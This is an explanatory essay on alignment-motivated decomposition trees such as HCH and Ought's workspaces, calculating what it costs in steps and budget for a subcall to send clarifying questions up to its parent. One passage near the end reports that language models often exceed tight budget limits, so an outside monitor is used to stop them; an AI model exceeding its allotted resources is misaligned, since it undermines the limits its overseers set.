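# What it costs to let subcalls send questions back up a decomposition tree

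## What is a decomposition tree, and why would a subcall need to question its parent?

A decomposition tree is a way of organising work on a question that is too large for one worker. One worker splits the question into subquestions and gives each to a separate worker, who may split it again. Answers pass back up until the worker at the top, the root, can combine them into an answer to the original question. The worker who poses a subquestion is the parent, and the worker who receives it is the child. A subcall is the act of posing a subquestion, together with the work it starts. The workers may be people or language models. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, are interested in these trees because they might let people supervise machines on questions that no single person could check.

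In most of these schemes, a child can send its parent only a finished answer, which causes problems when the parent's instructions are unclear.

### A hundred copies, and then HCH

*Factored Cognition*, by the research non-profit Ought, explains the idea with a thought experiment. It begins with the questions that one person can answer in 15 minutes at a computer. She can look up facts and do calculations, but she cannot learn an unfamiliar field of physics. She is then allowed to delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, each as able and motivated as she is. Each copy has its own 15 minutes but runs so fast that she sees its answer immediately. Next, each copy is given 100 copies of its own. The first round of delegation adds 25 hours of thought to her 15 minutes, and the second adds another 2,500 hours, more than a working year, although no one thinks for longer than 15 minutes.

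Mechanisms of this kind break sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks, an approach Ought calls factored cognition. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* asks whether combining enough short, nearly context-free tasks could solve any cognitive problem to any standard, and concedes that the reasonable expectation is no. If it could, then among other things, many people working for fifteen minutes each could replace one person's years of learning.

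Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose work Ought drew on, describes an unlimited version of this recursion in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018; first posted in January 2016). He imagines a man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers a question Q by "perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer question Q" if Hugh had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano calls this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considers it the best way he knows to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he grants that it has plenty of problems.

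Nothing in that definition obliges Hugh to do any work. If he passes every question on unchanged, the result is an endless tower of idle Hughs, as the commenter Vaniver pointed out under Christiano's post. Vaniver's remedy is for Hugh to answer what he can and split what he cannot. Faced with a mathematical conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would prove it and ask for each of them separately; the copy working on the first lemma might in turn need three smaller ones. Parent and child normally communicate at two moments only, when the subcall begins and when it ends. Vaniver does let a copy report that it made no progress, but such a report closes the subcall. It is a poor answer, and not a question. (A variant, strong HCH, permits follow-up messages.)

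### Why supervisors of AI systems care

Decomposition appeals to people who want to supervise AI systems because ordinary training eventually reaches tasks that humans can't teach well. Ought considers two direct methods, which it admits are straw men. The first trains a model on pairs of tasks and solutions, but those solutions are no better than humans can write. The second rewards whatever solutions seem good, which optimises for seeming good rather than being good.

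*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) proposes a different procedure, iterated amplification. A human expert picks a series of subquestions to help answer a question. Copies of the current model answer them, and the expert uses the subanswers to decide how to answer the original question. The model then learns from what the expert and the copies produced together. As the model improves, so does the combination of expert and copies, and the cycle repeats. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the expert combines the subanswers, and the procedure uses no outside measure. It therefore suits its target, which *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes as questions whose answers an unaided user can hardly judge directly.

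A decomposition tree also gives people reasoning steps to supervise. The tutorial edition of Ought's *Factored Cognition* contrasts outcome-based systems, which learn end to end and where people supervise only the final result, with process-based systems, where people can follow how the task divides and supervise the reasoning steps themselves.

Decomposition works only if the pieces stay small. Ought treats each worker as a function from text to text. The worker receives a string, returns another within 15 minutes, and leaves for good. Ought does this mainly to prepare for machine learning, since a learner can more plausibly imitate a short contribution made in a narrow context than two weeks of somebody's private thought. The worker on a subcall is therefore deliberately kept from knowing the larger problem, and any proposal to let the worker find out more has to take that into account.

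### Workspaces, budgets and steps

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a tree in which each worker sees a workspace with room for one question, its subquestions and their answers, and a reply. Each subquestion goes to another worker, who gets the same kind of workspace and can ask subquestions in turn. In Ought's example, the worker at the top has to multiply 351 × 5019. She asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. She then has another worker add these two figures and one more 5019, and she replies with 1,761,669.

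If the number of calls has no limit, this is HCH again. To keep the work finite, Ought gives each workspace a budget. A worker who makes a subcall sets the most it may use from her budget, and when the answer comes back she deducts what it actually used. A designer can also impose a depth limit, the largest number of levels of subquestions allowed below the root. Trees within such limits can still be enormous. Another commenter under Christiano's post, cousin_it, asked what HCH could do with one day of thought per person, ten queries each and ten levels in all. That comes to about 1.1 billion person-days if everybody uses every query. Christiano guessed that this might be enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could also pass on pointers, which are references to data that they need not read. He said most people are less optimistic, and cousin_it objected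 that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

If a worker's clock stops while she waits for a subcall, she gains extra time to think, which defeats the purpose of the time limit. Ought prefers to replace her. One worker handles the workspace up to the subcall, and another takes over once the answer arrives, using the notes the first worker left there. The natural unit of work is then the step, which is one turn by one worker on one workspace. A budget is the number of steps that a workspace and everything below it may use.

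Under this arrangement, the person now working in the parent's workspace may not be the person who wrote the subquestion. A subcall that consults its parent can therefore count on that person to know only what the workspace records.

Language-model systems have similar mechanisms. In *AOrchestra* (2026), for example, a main agent creates subagents as it needs them, and the subagent prompts begin with the current step, the maximum number of steps and the number remaining. One includes an instruction to finish at once when five or fewer steps remain, and another includes a warning that a subagent loses its work if it runs out of steps before finishing.

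### What would the heat pump cost?

Suppose a household asks whether it should replace its gas boiler with a heat pump. The root splits the question into three, and one child receives only "What would the heat pump cost?" This could mean the purchase price, the yearly running cost or the cost over the machine's lifetime. If, say, the heat pump costs £12,000 to buy and install, costs £1,000 a year to run and lasts 15 years, the correct answer could be £12,000, £1,000 or £27,000.

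The child could work out any of these and still not know which to send. More research on heat pumps will not help, because the missing fact is about the parent's plan. The root's workspace should contain that fact. If another of the root's subquestions asks what the household pays for gas each year, the parent needs the running cost for comparison. If the notes list savings of £10,000, it needs the purchase price. If the plan is to compare the two machines over 15 years, it needs the lifetime cost. A few words from the parent would tell the child which one it needs. Without them, the child may return a correct number that leads the root to the wrong conclusion.

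The multiplication didn't have this problem, since "300 × 5019" means the same to everyone. Ought wants each worker to "return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you". A child can do that for arithmetic without knowing anything about its parent, but not for a question about cost. Ought's taxonomy includes a simpler case of this problem, in which a worker would like to ask the parent which unit of measurement to use.

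Often the parent should have written a better question. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that at first gave its subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish and could not steer them in the meantime, so a subagent that misread its instructions could complete the wrong task. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. This is a developer's account of one failure and gives no rate, but it shows that the heat-pump problem has arisen in a working system.

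More recent designs also make the parent responsible for supplying the context a subcall needs. The orchestration rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how well models delegate, require every subagent prompt to be self-contained. In the system that *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes, a subagent cannot see the conversation of the orchestrator, the agent that dispatched it. It works from the instructions, notes and files it receives, which may include an earlier agent's memo or a list of false statements with their counterexamples. *AOrchestra* also gives the subagent the original question for reference.

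These measures surely reduce the number of misreadings, but cannot remove them all. Seeing the original question would do little to help the heat-pump child, because purchase price, running cost and lifetime cost all bear on whether to replace a boiler. A parent also cannot resolve an ambiguity that it has not noticed. The child may discover from installers' quotations that the price depends on whether the house also gets new radiators, which the parent may never have considered. Context that guards against every possible misunderstanding also takes time to write and read in every subcall, including the many where the child would have understood without it. The added material also makes each subcall's context less narrow, and that narrowness made the tree attractive for supervision.

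Alternatively, the child can ask an upward question, which is a question it sends to its parent before giving its own answer. A return channel is any mechanism that carries these questions up and the replies back down.

### An idealised tree

Calculating the overhead of a return channel requires a tree of known size, so this example assumes that every question above the bottom level has exactly three subquestions and that there are four levels below the root. No published system has exactly this form, and the figures that follow are calculated from these assumptions. The levels hold 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 workspaces, for a total of 121.

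A workspace with children takes two steps. One worker splits the question and poses all three subquestions together, and another combines the answers. (Ought's multiplication would need an extra step, because its final sum depends on the earlier products.) A leaf, or workspace at the bottom of the tree, takes one step, in which a worker answers the question. The 40 workspaces with children take 80 steps and the 81 leaves take 81, for a total of 161.

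| Level | Workspaces | Steps in each workspace | Steps on the whole level | Steps in the subtree under one workspace, itself included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 161 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 53 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 18 | 17 |
| 3 | 27 | 2 | 54 | 5 |
| 4 (leaves) | 81 | 1 | 81 | 1 |

To calculate the last column, let S(h) be the number of steps in a subtree with h levels below its top workspace. Then S(0) = 1 and S(h) = 2 + 3 × S(h − 1), so S(h) = 2 × 3^h − 1. The heat-pump child sits on level 1, so its subtree has 53 steps, about a third of the whole tree. If it picks the wrong reading, it can waste all 53 on a number that its parent cannot use, while a leaf that makes the same mistake wastes one step.

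An upward question from the heat-pump child can disturb this tree's budget, depth, halting and shape. A root with exactly 161 steps, which gives 53 to each child and needs two for itself, has none left for a reply. The tree may also get deeper, since the parent may have to pose new subquestions or question its own parent before it can reply. Halting is no longer guaranteed, because parent and child could keep exchanging questions without reaching an answer. The tree's shape changes if the root answers the heat-pump child with something it has just learned from the child working on gas bills, because information then passes between two branches whose results would otherwise have been combined only in the final answer.

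## How could a child reach its parent in HCH and in Ought's workspaces?

In HCH as Christiano first described it, a child sends its parent one message, its answer. The answer can contain whatever Hugh would write, so the heat-pump child could use it to explain that it has stopped because it can't choose between three readings of the question. The parent could then ask a fresh copy a clearer question.

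How well this works depends on when the child notices the problem. If it sees the ambiguity on first reading, it has done no work, so a fresh copy loses nothing by starting again. But if it learns about the new radiators from the installers' quotations, it may already have half of its subtree's results, and the fresh copy gets those only if the old one put them in its report and the parent copied them into the new question.

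In the comment on Christiano's post, Vaniver also suggested sending more information down the tree to catch circular dependencies, in which A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. Hugh could pass on a count of how many times the question has been subdivided, or the whole chain of questions above it. The chain could also help a worker deep in the tree who is pricing radiators understand what they are for. It does little for the heat-pump child, because that child's only ancestor is the boiler question.

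### Strong HCH

Christiano also proposed a variant called strong HCH (the original is now called weak HCH). In strong HCH, a parent can send another message to a child that has already replied, and messages can contain pointers to other agents as well as text. Ought calls this internal dialog and credits Christiano's *Strong HCH* with introducing it.

Under both permissions, the parent sends the first message and decides whether to send another. But a child can reply to the subquestion with a question of its own, and the parent can then send the missing fact to the same child. That child still has its notes and results, so the child with the radiator problem loses no work.

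A parent could also give its child a pointer to an agent that can answer questions on the parent's behalf. Ought does not propose this, but in one of its examples, a parent tells an agent to let two others debate a question and to return a list of their arguments. The agent can evidently talk to the two whose pointers it has received. Similarly, the root could explain its plan to an agent and pass the heat-pump child a pointer to that agent along with the subquestion. The child could then ask the agent which cost the root needs, with no further work from the root. However, the agent would know only what the root had explained. It could tell the child that the plan covers 15 years, but if the root had never considered new radiators, the agent would have no basis for deciding whether to count them.

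Strong HCH is also formally more powerful than weak HCH. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves that weak HCH can solve at least the yes-or-no problems in EXP, which a computer can solve in exponential time, and that strong HCH can solve those in R, which any algorithm can solve. The proofs assume a perfectly trained model and a human who can carry out any computation of polynomial length. The extra power comes from pointers, which let a worker handle an object of any size while reading only a small part of it. These results have little bearing on clarification, because the problems in the proofs are formal and have only one interpretation, so a child has nothing to ask about.

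### Agents as versions

In the simpler workspaces in Ought's taxonomy, asking a subquestion both creates a worker and sends it a message. Ought's notation for follow-up messages separates these steps. The command "instantiate" returns a pointer, @1, to an agent that has received no messages. When the parent sends @1 a message, it gets a reply and a new pointer, @2, to the agent as it is after the exchange. In Ought's example, the parent asks for the size of a football field and learns that an American one covers 4,351 square metres. It then sends "What about a soccer field?" to @2, because the question would make no sense to @1, which has not received the first question. The parent gets back 7,140 square metres and another pointer, @3.

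Sending a message never alters an existing version. The parent keeps all its pointers and can write to any of them as often as it likes. If the heat-pump child settles on the purchase price and the root then asks about the other costs, the root might end up with these four versions:

| Pointer | Messages the agent has received | Its latest reply |
|---|---|---|
| @1 | None | None |
| @2 | "What would the heat pump cost?" | £12,000 |
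| @3 | The same, then "What about a year's running?" | £1,000 |
| @4 | The same as @2, then "What about its whole lifetime?" | £27,000 |

The root obtained @4 by returning to @2, so that version of the agent knows nothing about the question on running costs.

Every follow-up in this example goes from parent to child, which is the only kind Ought demonstrates. Such a follow-up can repair a misreading only after it has happened, and only if the parent notices. A bare "£12,000" looks right to a root that had the lifetime cost in mind. The child saw three possible readings, but the root can't tell this from the number. A fuller answer, such as "£12,000 to buy and install", would at least show the root that it had received the wrong figure.

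With an upward question, the child could ask about an ambiguity it has noticed before choosing a reading. Ought's notation can already express this if the child sends its question as a reply. Here, @2 is an agent that has received "What would the heat pump cost?" and replied by asking which cost the root means. The root sends "The total over 15 years" to @2 and gets back £27,000 and a pointer, @3. This needs no new command, but it does need a convention, because the parent must recognise that the first reply is not yet an answer and be ready to send another message.

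The notation also almost lets a child write to its parent directly. Since a workspace with follow-ups no longer has one question and one answer, Ought rewrites it as a sequence of observations and actions. A worker observes a message, asks a subquestion, observes the result, replies, and may then observe another message. Messages from the parent appear under names such as @1 and @3, and Ought explains that @3 in its example is the name of the parent's workspace. (Each workspace numbers its own pointers, so this is not the @3 in the table.) The child therefore has a name for its parent and a command for sending messages to agents by name, but Ought never uses the command with the parent's name. The taxonomy mentions only one question directed at a parent, about units of measurement, and there Ought suggests reading the ancestors' workspaces instead.

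Direct messages to the parent would create a problem that questions in replies avoid. Under Ought's rule, a root that replied to the heat-pump child would become a new version, while the version that asked the subquestion kept waiting, unchanged. *dwimmer* (paulfchristiano), a rough prototype of a question-answering system, already applies this rule to messages sent down the tree. Asking a question in dwimmer returns the response and a channel for follow-ups. Sending a follow-up returns a new channel and leaves the old one unchanged, and sending the same message to the old channel again will generally get the same response.

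Suppose the root's notes do not fix a period for the comparison, and the worker who replies to the child decides on 15 years. If the rule also holds for upward messages, that decision exists only in the new version of the root. The £27,000 arrives in the old version, where the next worker may well compare it with a single year's gas. If the root's other two children also sent questions, each would get its reply from a separate version of the root, and a worker in one version could choose 15 years while a worker in another chose 10.

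The child can reduce the risk by repeating the agreed reading in its answer ("£27,000 over 15 years"), but that would not prevent the contradictory replies. To prevent those, a system would have to keep a single version history for each parent that included every upward question and every reply. A question sent as a reply needs no extra mechanism for this, because the parent's workspace records it before the parent does anything else.

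### Carrying on with a different worker

Unlike a stored program, a person can't be restarted from the exact state of mind she was in when she answered a question an hour ago, let alone restarted separately for each follow-up. Ought instead lets a different worker continue from the written workspace, as it does when a worker would otherwise have to wait on subcalls. A pointer such as @2 then refers to a state of the workspace rather than a person's state of mind, so different people can handle different messages to it. Ought accepts losing whatever the earlier worker had only in her head, and relies on the workspace to give her successors roughly the same understanding.

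With an upward question, this replacement happens in both the parent's and the child's workspaces. For example, Ann poses the three subquestions at the root and notes that the comparison should cover 15 years. Ben opens the heat-pump workspace, cannot choose between the readings, and writes a question to the root. Carol opens the root's workspace, finds Ann's note next to Ben's question, and replies that the root needs the total over 15 years. Dan then takes over the heat-pump workspace with Ben's notes and Carol's reply, so no one has to wait or remember anything.

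The procedure is weaker if Ann left no note, because Carol, like Ben, never knew what Ann intended. But Carol can see the other two subquestions, which Ben could not, and choose the reading that fits them. Her reply is then more a new decision about the plan than a clarification of it. She has to record it in the root's workspace as well as send it to the child, or the person who later combines the answers will not know about it.

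Ought considers going further and giving each worker her full 15 minutes for one action on one workspace. It suggests this while discussing editable workspaces, where a worker sees only the current text and not what her predecessors deleted. Clarifications are especially vulnerable to deletion. If someone shortened the root's notes and removed Carol's exchange with Ben, the 15-year period could be lost just before a worker needed it.

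Ought left internal dialog out of the practical system it recommended. That system, *Networks of Workspaces*, combines subquestions, pointers, editable workspaces that persist after an answer, and the reuse of earlier work. Ought argues that dialog and edits can fill similar roles, and that when somebody edits a workspace, it is a hassle to update a whole dialog that depended on it. It adds that dialog brings little benefit once workers can pass pointers to data, because each worker has too little time to build up much internal state.

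That last argument is a good one against keeping a particular worker available for her memory. It has less force against upward questions, because the heat-pump child needs something from the parent's plan rather than from anyone's memory. A pointer to the root's notes would supply the period if Ann had written it down. If nobody had chosen a period yet, the pointer would not help, because someone would still have to choose one at the root.

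The recommended system does include a conversation with the outside user, partly to gather the personal background a cost-benefit analysis needs. Ought would give the system a pointer to the transcript so far and ask what message to send next. When the user responds, the system reruns the whole computation with the longer transcript, reusing any results the new message doesn't affect. The root could therefore ask the household how long it plans to stay in the house, but Ought provides no equivalent way for the root's children to ask the root a question.

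### The commands in the tools

In a talk that Ought published in 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller describes a basic workspace in which a worker can reply to the question, edit a scratchpad or ask subquestions. Discussing other ways to build such a system, he says "we might include actions for asking clarifying questions". He does not say who would receive these questions, and he refers listeners to the taxonomy for details. The tools he mentions include a Javascript port of parts of ALBA, Christiano's scheme for training an aligned learner, and *Patchwork*, Ought's command-line program for trying out HCH. Ought later described Mosaic, a web app for experiments with people.

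| Tool | What a worker can do | Can a parent follow up with a child? | Can a child question its parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuhlmüller's basic workspace | Reply, edit notes, ask subquestions | Not mentioned | Clarifying questions are a possible addition |
| Javascript port of ALBA | Commands including ask, reply, view and reflect | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| *dwimmer* | View, ask, reply, and delete or correct earlier entries | Yes, through a channel | No command for it |
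| *Patchwork* | Ask, edit notes, open a pointer, reply | No command for it | No command for it |
| Mosaic | Pose subquestions and share out time, within limits on length | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of these tools has a documented command for questioning a parent. The evidence is strongest for *Patchwork* and *dwimmer*, whose documentation lists their commands. Stuhlmüller introduces the ALBA port's commands with the word "including", so there may be others. Unlike Ought's apps, Christiano's original code, *alba* (paulfchristiano), was meant to be precise about how his proposed scheme would work, and he ran it with mocked-up AI capabilities. Affable, the successor to *Patchwork*, has a similar command-line interface, and Ought mentions no upward command there either.

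*dwimmer* probably comes closest to describing a child asking its parent a question. Christiano defines its "reply" command as sending a message to the parent process, and the message doesn't have to be an answer. His example of a follow-up is a parent asking "how reliable is that answer?" A child could reply with a question and the parent could respond through the channel, as in Ought's notation, but he doesn't describe anyone doing this.

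Adding a proper upward command would take some work, but the tools' basic design does not rule it out. Stuhlmüller describes a worker as a fixed rule that takes a context, an unchanging snapshot of a workspace, and produces an action, which the system then turns into new contexts. Asking a subquestion creates an updated context for the parent, with a reference to the subquestion, and an initial context for the child. An upward question could similarly create an updated context for the child, which now awaits a reply, and one for the parent that displays the child's question. A worker who opens a new subquestion has almost nothing to read, but one who opens the parent's context has to understand the plan, the notes and perhaps several answers before she can write a few words back. Stuhlmüller allows at most a few minutes for an action.

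*Patchwork* would also need a different rule about waiting. A parent there can pass around a pointer to an answer that does not exist yet. It goes on hold only when it opens the pointer, and it stays on hold until the answer is ready. During that time it could not reply to a question from the child it was waiting for unless the program had some other way to wake it. Mosaic has a similar obstacle, since its scheduler ensures subquestions are resolved before their parents.

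A child in *Patchwork* also could not safely put its question in the reply. The root might already have given another child the pointer to the heat pump's cost, with instructions to subtract the gas bills. That child would open the pointer and find a question about purchase prices instead of a number. Ought anticipates this kind of problem with the example of a worker who has to compute "7 * [I can't answer that question]". It suggests preparing two continuations for each subquestion, one for success and one for failure. The system would start on the likelier one and go back to run the other if it had guessed wrong. This scheme could easily include a third continuation for a child that needs to know something first, though Ought does not discuss one.

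*Patchwork* stores the action a worker takes in a given context and repeats it whenever an identical context comes up. If a hundred parents ask "What would the heat pump cost?", their children all start from the same context, so one worker's action serves them all. If that worker guesses "£12,000", every parent receives the guess, including those who wanted something else. If she asks which cost the parent means, the program can repeat her question a hundred times without further human work. But the parents' replies may differ, and from then on only those who gave the same reply can share results. An upward question therefore reduces reuse, though some of the lost reuse would have sent the same wrong answer to many parents.

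Ought also describes what a parent can do when it discovers that its badly worded question has led to a large tree of subcomputations. The parent can ask a corrected question and attach a pointer to the earlier computation, so that the new workers can look through it and reuse what they need. In the heat-pump example, this would save part of the 53 steps that the misreading might otherwise waste. The parent still has to start the correction, after the wrong answer has come back.

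### Ought's sessions with people

The participants in Ought's 2018 experiments were people who could easily have told the organisers that they did not understand a subquestion. In the second half of that year, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with Mosaic. Each had seven to ten participants, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations, and participants' combined time across all sessions was about 50 hours. All but one session used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. In all but the last, participants worked under time limits, usually 90 seconds for each workspace.

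Ought's participants completed only a few of the questions they attempted. According to Ought, a question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes takes at least one to two hours when a group has to divide it up in this way. Ought thought that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It described the sessions as exploratory, intended to improve its methods, and was reluctant to draw conclusions about factored cognition from them.

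The sessions provide even less evidence about upward questions. Ought did not compare trees with and without a return channel, and its summary gives no count of subquestions that a child misread. Participants could also communicate outside the tree, for instance in a chat during the second session, where they met to discuss strategy and any issues that arose. Ought does not report that anyone used the chat to ask what a subquestion meant. If anyone did, the resulting tree would look better than one built by isolated workers, and the workspaces would not show why.

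Some of Ought's lessons do concern when people would need to ask. It came to prefer a mostly stable group that could build up expertise together, and such a group may learn what its members usually mean. It also found that participants had not agreed on whether to use all the time they received or return what they could not use well, which a child might reasonably ask its parent. Ought later preferred limiting length to limiting time, which would suit short clarifications. The question "Purchase price, yearly running cost or lifetime cost?" would use 53 of the 400 characters allowed in its example.

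Ought also included oracles in Mosaic, who are people with full background information and unlimited budgets. They answer the less interesting subquestions directly, which saves time. But the trees are a poor test of clarification where oracles answer, because someone who knows the whole problem is unlikely to wonder which cost the root question refers to.

A separate experiment, Relay, had no tree of parents and children. Participants worked on mathematical programming puzzles one after another. Each had 10 minutes and then left notes for the next person. A participant who inherited unclear notes had much the same difficulty as the heat-pump child. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts at 40 problems and solved four. Strategies that seemed to help included restating the problem more simply for the next participant and marking the tasks that still had to be made more concrete. Both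 are ways to answer a successor's questions in advance. Ought could not say how much dividing the work contributed to the failures, because some participants could not have solved the puzzles on their own either.

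## What does one upward question cost, and whose budget pays for it?

In a tree with a limited budget, every step counts against some workspace's share, including the steps workers spend asking their parents questions. Under Ought's budget rule, which Ought attributes to Christiano's ALBA code, when a subcall returns, the parent deducts what the subcall used.

If the root gives the heat-pump child 53 steps and the child uses 40, the root gets the other 13 back, but only when the subcall ends. An upward question comes before that. If the child stops after one step to ask which cost the root needs, a worker at the root has to take a step to reply, and the rule does not determine whose budget covers that step. The root also doesn't know how many steps the child has used so far, only that it may use up to 53.

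*Patchwork* and *dwimmer* have no command for questioning a parent, but Christiano documents one in his ALBA code, which he published as paulfchristiano. Each message a worker receives begins with a pointer to its sender, and the worker can address queries to that pointer, as in "ask@1 what do you mean?" His README does not mention budgets, so it is unclear whose budget the parent's reply counts against.

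A child can avoid the gap by sending its question as a reply, since that ends the subcall. The heat-pump child uses one step to ask, and the other 52 go back to the root. The root spends one of them on its reply and can give the child the remaining 51. Ought's rule covers this unchanged. However, the child's subtree still needs 53 steps, so the question and the reply both in effect came out of the child's budget.

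### Two steps for every level

A question to the parent adds two steps to the tree. One is the parent's reply. The other is an extra turn in the child's workspace, which somebody has to take once the reply arrives because the first worker there used her turn to ask.

If the parent can't answer the question, it can pass it to its own parent. Each workspace in between needs one step to pass the question up and another to pass the reply down. When the ancestor that can answer is k levels up, there are k − 1 such workspaces, so the question adds 2 + 2 × (k − 1) = 2k steps. If only the root can answer a leaf's question, asking it adds eight steps to the tree, although the leaf's own work takes one.

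The idealised tree has 120 children. If each asks one question, the extra steps are as follows:

| Level | Children asking | Extra steps if the parent answers | Extra steps if the root answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| 3 | 27 | 54 | 162 |
| 4 | 81 | 162 | 648 |
| Total | 120 | 240 | 852 |

The tree takes 161 steps without questions, 401 if parents can answer their own children's questions, and 1,013 if every question has to go to the root. These totals are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that one reply settles each question and that writing the reply doesn't require a new subcall.

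The root replies to three questions in the first case and to all 120 in the second. In the second case, the workspaces in between mostly relay messages. Each workspace on level 1 has 39 others below it and uses 78 of its 81 steps to pass their questions up and the replies down.

Real trees would presumably fall between the two. If each workspace below the root escalated one in ten of the questions that reached it, the 120 questions would add about 266 steps on average, not much more than 240. If each escalated half, the 120 questions would add about 431 steps.

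The number of extra steps also depends on which children ask. If only one child in ten has a question and its parent can answer, the tree needs about 24 extra steps, or 15 per cent more. When every child asks, the leaves account for 162 of the 240 extra steps because there are so many of them. If only the other 39 children could ask, the tree would need 239 steps in all. A leaf that guesses wrongly wastes just one step of its own, but whether its question is worth the extra steps also depends on how the wrong answer affects the work further up the tree.

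If every subquestion carried a pointer to the root, the relays would be unnecessary. A question to the root would take two steps from any level, and the total would fall back to 401. The root would still have to send 120 replies, many to workspaces whose subquestions had never appeared there. A worker at the root might have to interpret a question about radiator valves without knowing who needed the answer.

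In Ought's 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller accepts very large computations as long as they are correct, because he expects learned models to replace them eventually using much less compute. A model might learn to answer "What would the heat pump cost over 15 years?" in one call, replacing a subtree of 53 steps. But it can't do this for "What would the heat pump cost?" if the right answer depends on something only the parent knows. It would still have to send a question up, and the parent would still have to reply.

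### What the parent has to keep back

A budget of 401 steps is enough only if each workspace has the steps it needs when questions arrive. Suppose each workspace's turns count against its own budget, so asking uses the child's steps and replying uses the parent's. The root should then keep five steps: one to split the question, three in reserve to reply to its children, and one to combine their answers. That leaves 132 for each child. Each lower workspace with children needs the same five steps, plus one to ask its own question upward.

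| Level | Budget of each workspace | Steps it keeps for itself | Reserve, included in those steps | Share it gives each child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 401 | 5 | 3 | 132 |
| 1 | 132 | 6 | 3 | 42 |
| 2 | 42 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 (leaves) | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |

A child with h levels below it needs B(h) = 6 + 3 × B(h − 1) steps, where B(0) = 2. This simplifies to B(h) = 5 × 3^h − 3.

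A root with 161 steps and no reserve has only one step left after giving its children their shares, and it needs that step to combine their answers. If the heat-pump child asks which cost it should find and the root uses its last step to reply, the answers can't be combined and the household gets nothing for the 161 steps. If the root saves the step, the child has to guess. The child is also one step short, because it needed all 53 of its steps for the work and used one to ask.

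*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a framework for limiting what AI agents consume. A parent agent can't give its children budgets that total more than its own, and it typically reserves 10 to 15 per cent for coordination and unexpected use. It can divide the rest equally, by the estimated difficulty of each task, or by letting the agents request amounts up to a cap. When an agent finishes, its unused budget goes into a pool for the others.

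The pool could give more steps to a root that has run out, but only after one of the root's children has finished. A child that notices an ambiguity on first reading will ask long before then, so the root needs some steps in reserve from the start.

Reserving a fixed percentage of steps for replies would suit the idealised tree badly. Fifteen per cent of the root's 401 steps is 60, but the root needs only three. On level 3, 15 per cent of 12 steps is less than two, so a parent there could reply to only one of its three children. The reserve should depend on how many questions a parent is likely to receive, which has little to do with the size of the subtrees below it. If every question went to the root, it would need 120 of the 1,013 steps, or about 12 per cent, which happens to fall within Ye and Tan's range. None of Ye and Tan's four experiments compares reserves of different sizes.

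### Charging the child or the parent

The allocation above splits the cost of a question between parent and child. A designer could also charge either of them for both steps, or set up a separate allowance that workers can spend only on questions. In the idealised tree, the root would then divide its 401 steps as follows:

| Charging rule | Root keeps | Root gives each child |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays for its own turn | 5 | 132 |
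| Child pays for both | 2 | 133 |
| Parent pays for both | 8 | 131 |
| Separate question allowance | 2 | 53 for work and 80 for questions |

The rules all use the same total number of steps, but they differ in which worker holds those steps before anyone asks a question and what else that worker can do with them.

If both steps come out of the child's budget, the child has a reason not to ask idle questions, because it could use those steps for research instead. The parent also keeps the step it needs to combine the answers, no matter how many questions it receives. But the child also loses steps when its parent's wording is bad, so it may guess instead of asking. The incentive to guess is strongest at the bottom of the tree, where a leaf would have three steps and a question would take two of them. If the leaf's budget also had to cover escalation all the way to the root, the leaf would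 need nine steps to do one step of work.

Taking the steps from the parent's budget gives the parent a reason to write clear subquestions, since each ambiguity uses up two of its steps. But the child has little reason to think before asking. If the root sets aside six steps for questions, three questions from the heat-pump child could use them all before the other children ask anything. The root could limit each child to one question, but a child with two good questions would then have to guess the answer to the second.

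A separate allowance partly avoids both problems. Asking doesn't use up the steps the child needs for its own work, and the parent knows the most it can lose. The 80 question steps for a child on level 1 would cover one question from each of the 40 workspaces in its subtree, including its own. But the parent has to set the allowance before it knows which of its subquestions are ambiguous. A child that can't use the steps for anything else may also ask questions it could have answered itself, unless it cares about returning steps it doesn't need.

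These arguments about incentives assume workers who respond to them. A copy of Hugh wants the original question answered and should not mind whose budget a step comes from. Even so, he might ask too often if his questions use the parent's budget, because he can't see what else the parent needs its steps for. Language models may not keep to a budget just because the prompt mentions one. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight limits, so they combine budget information in the prompt with an outside monitor that stops an agent once it has exceeded its budget.

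### Asking for more steps

An upward question can also be a request for a larger budget. Ought considers budget increases for workspaces that persist after their first answer. Its best guess is that a parent should give a new workspace a small share, which the parent can raise later. An increase marks the workspace as stale, so a worker has to look at it again with the larger budget in mind. Workspaces can also return unused budget.

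Ought doesn't say how the parent would know that a child needs more. The heat-pump child might discover that it has to price new radiators as well, which the root would never learn from its own workspace. With a return channel, the child could tell it. (In the system that Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, describe, a subagent can pause its work and ask for a different execution budget.)

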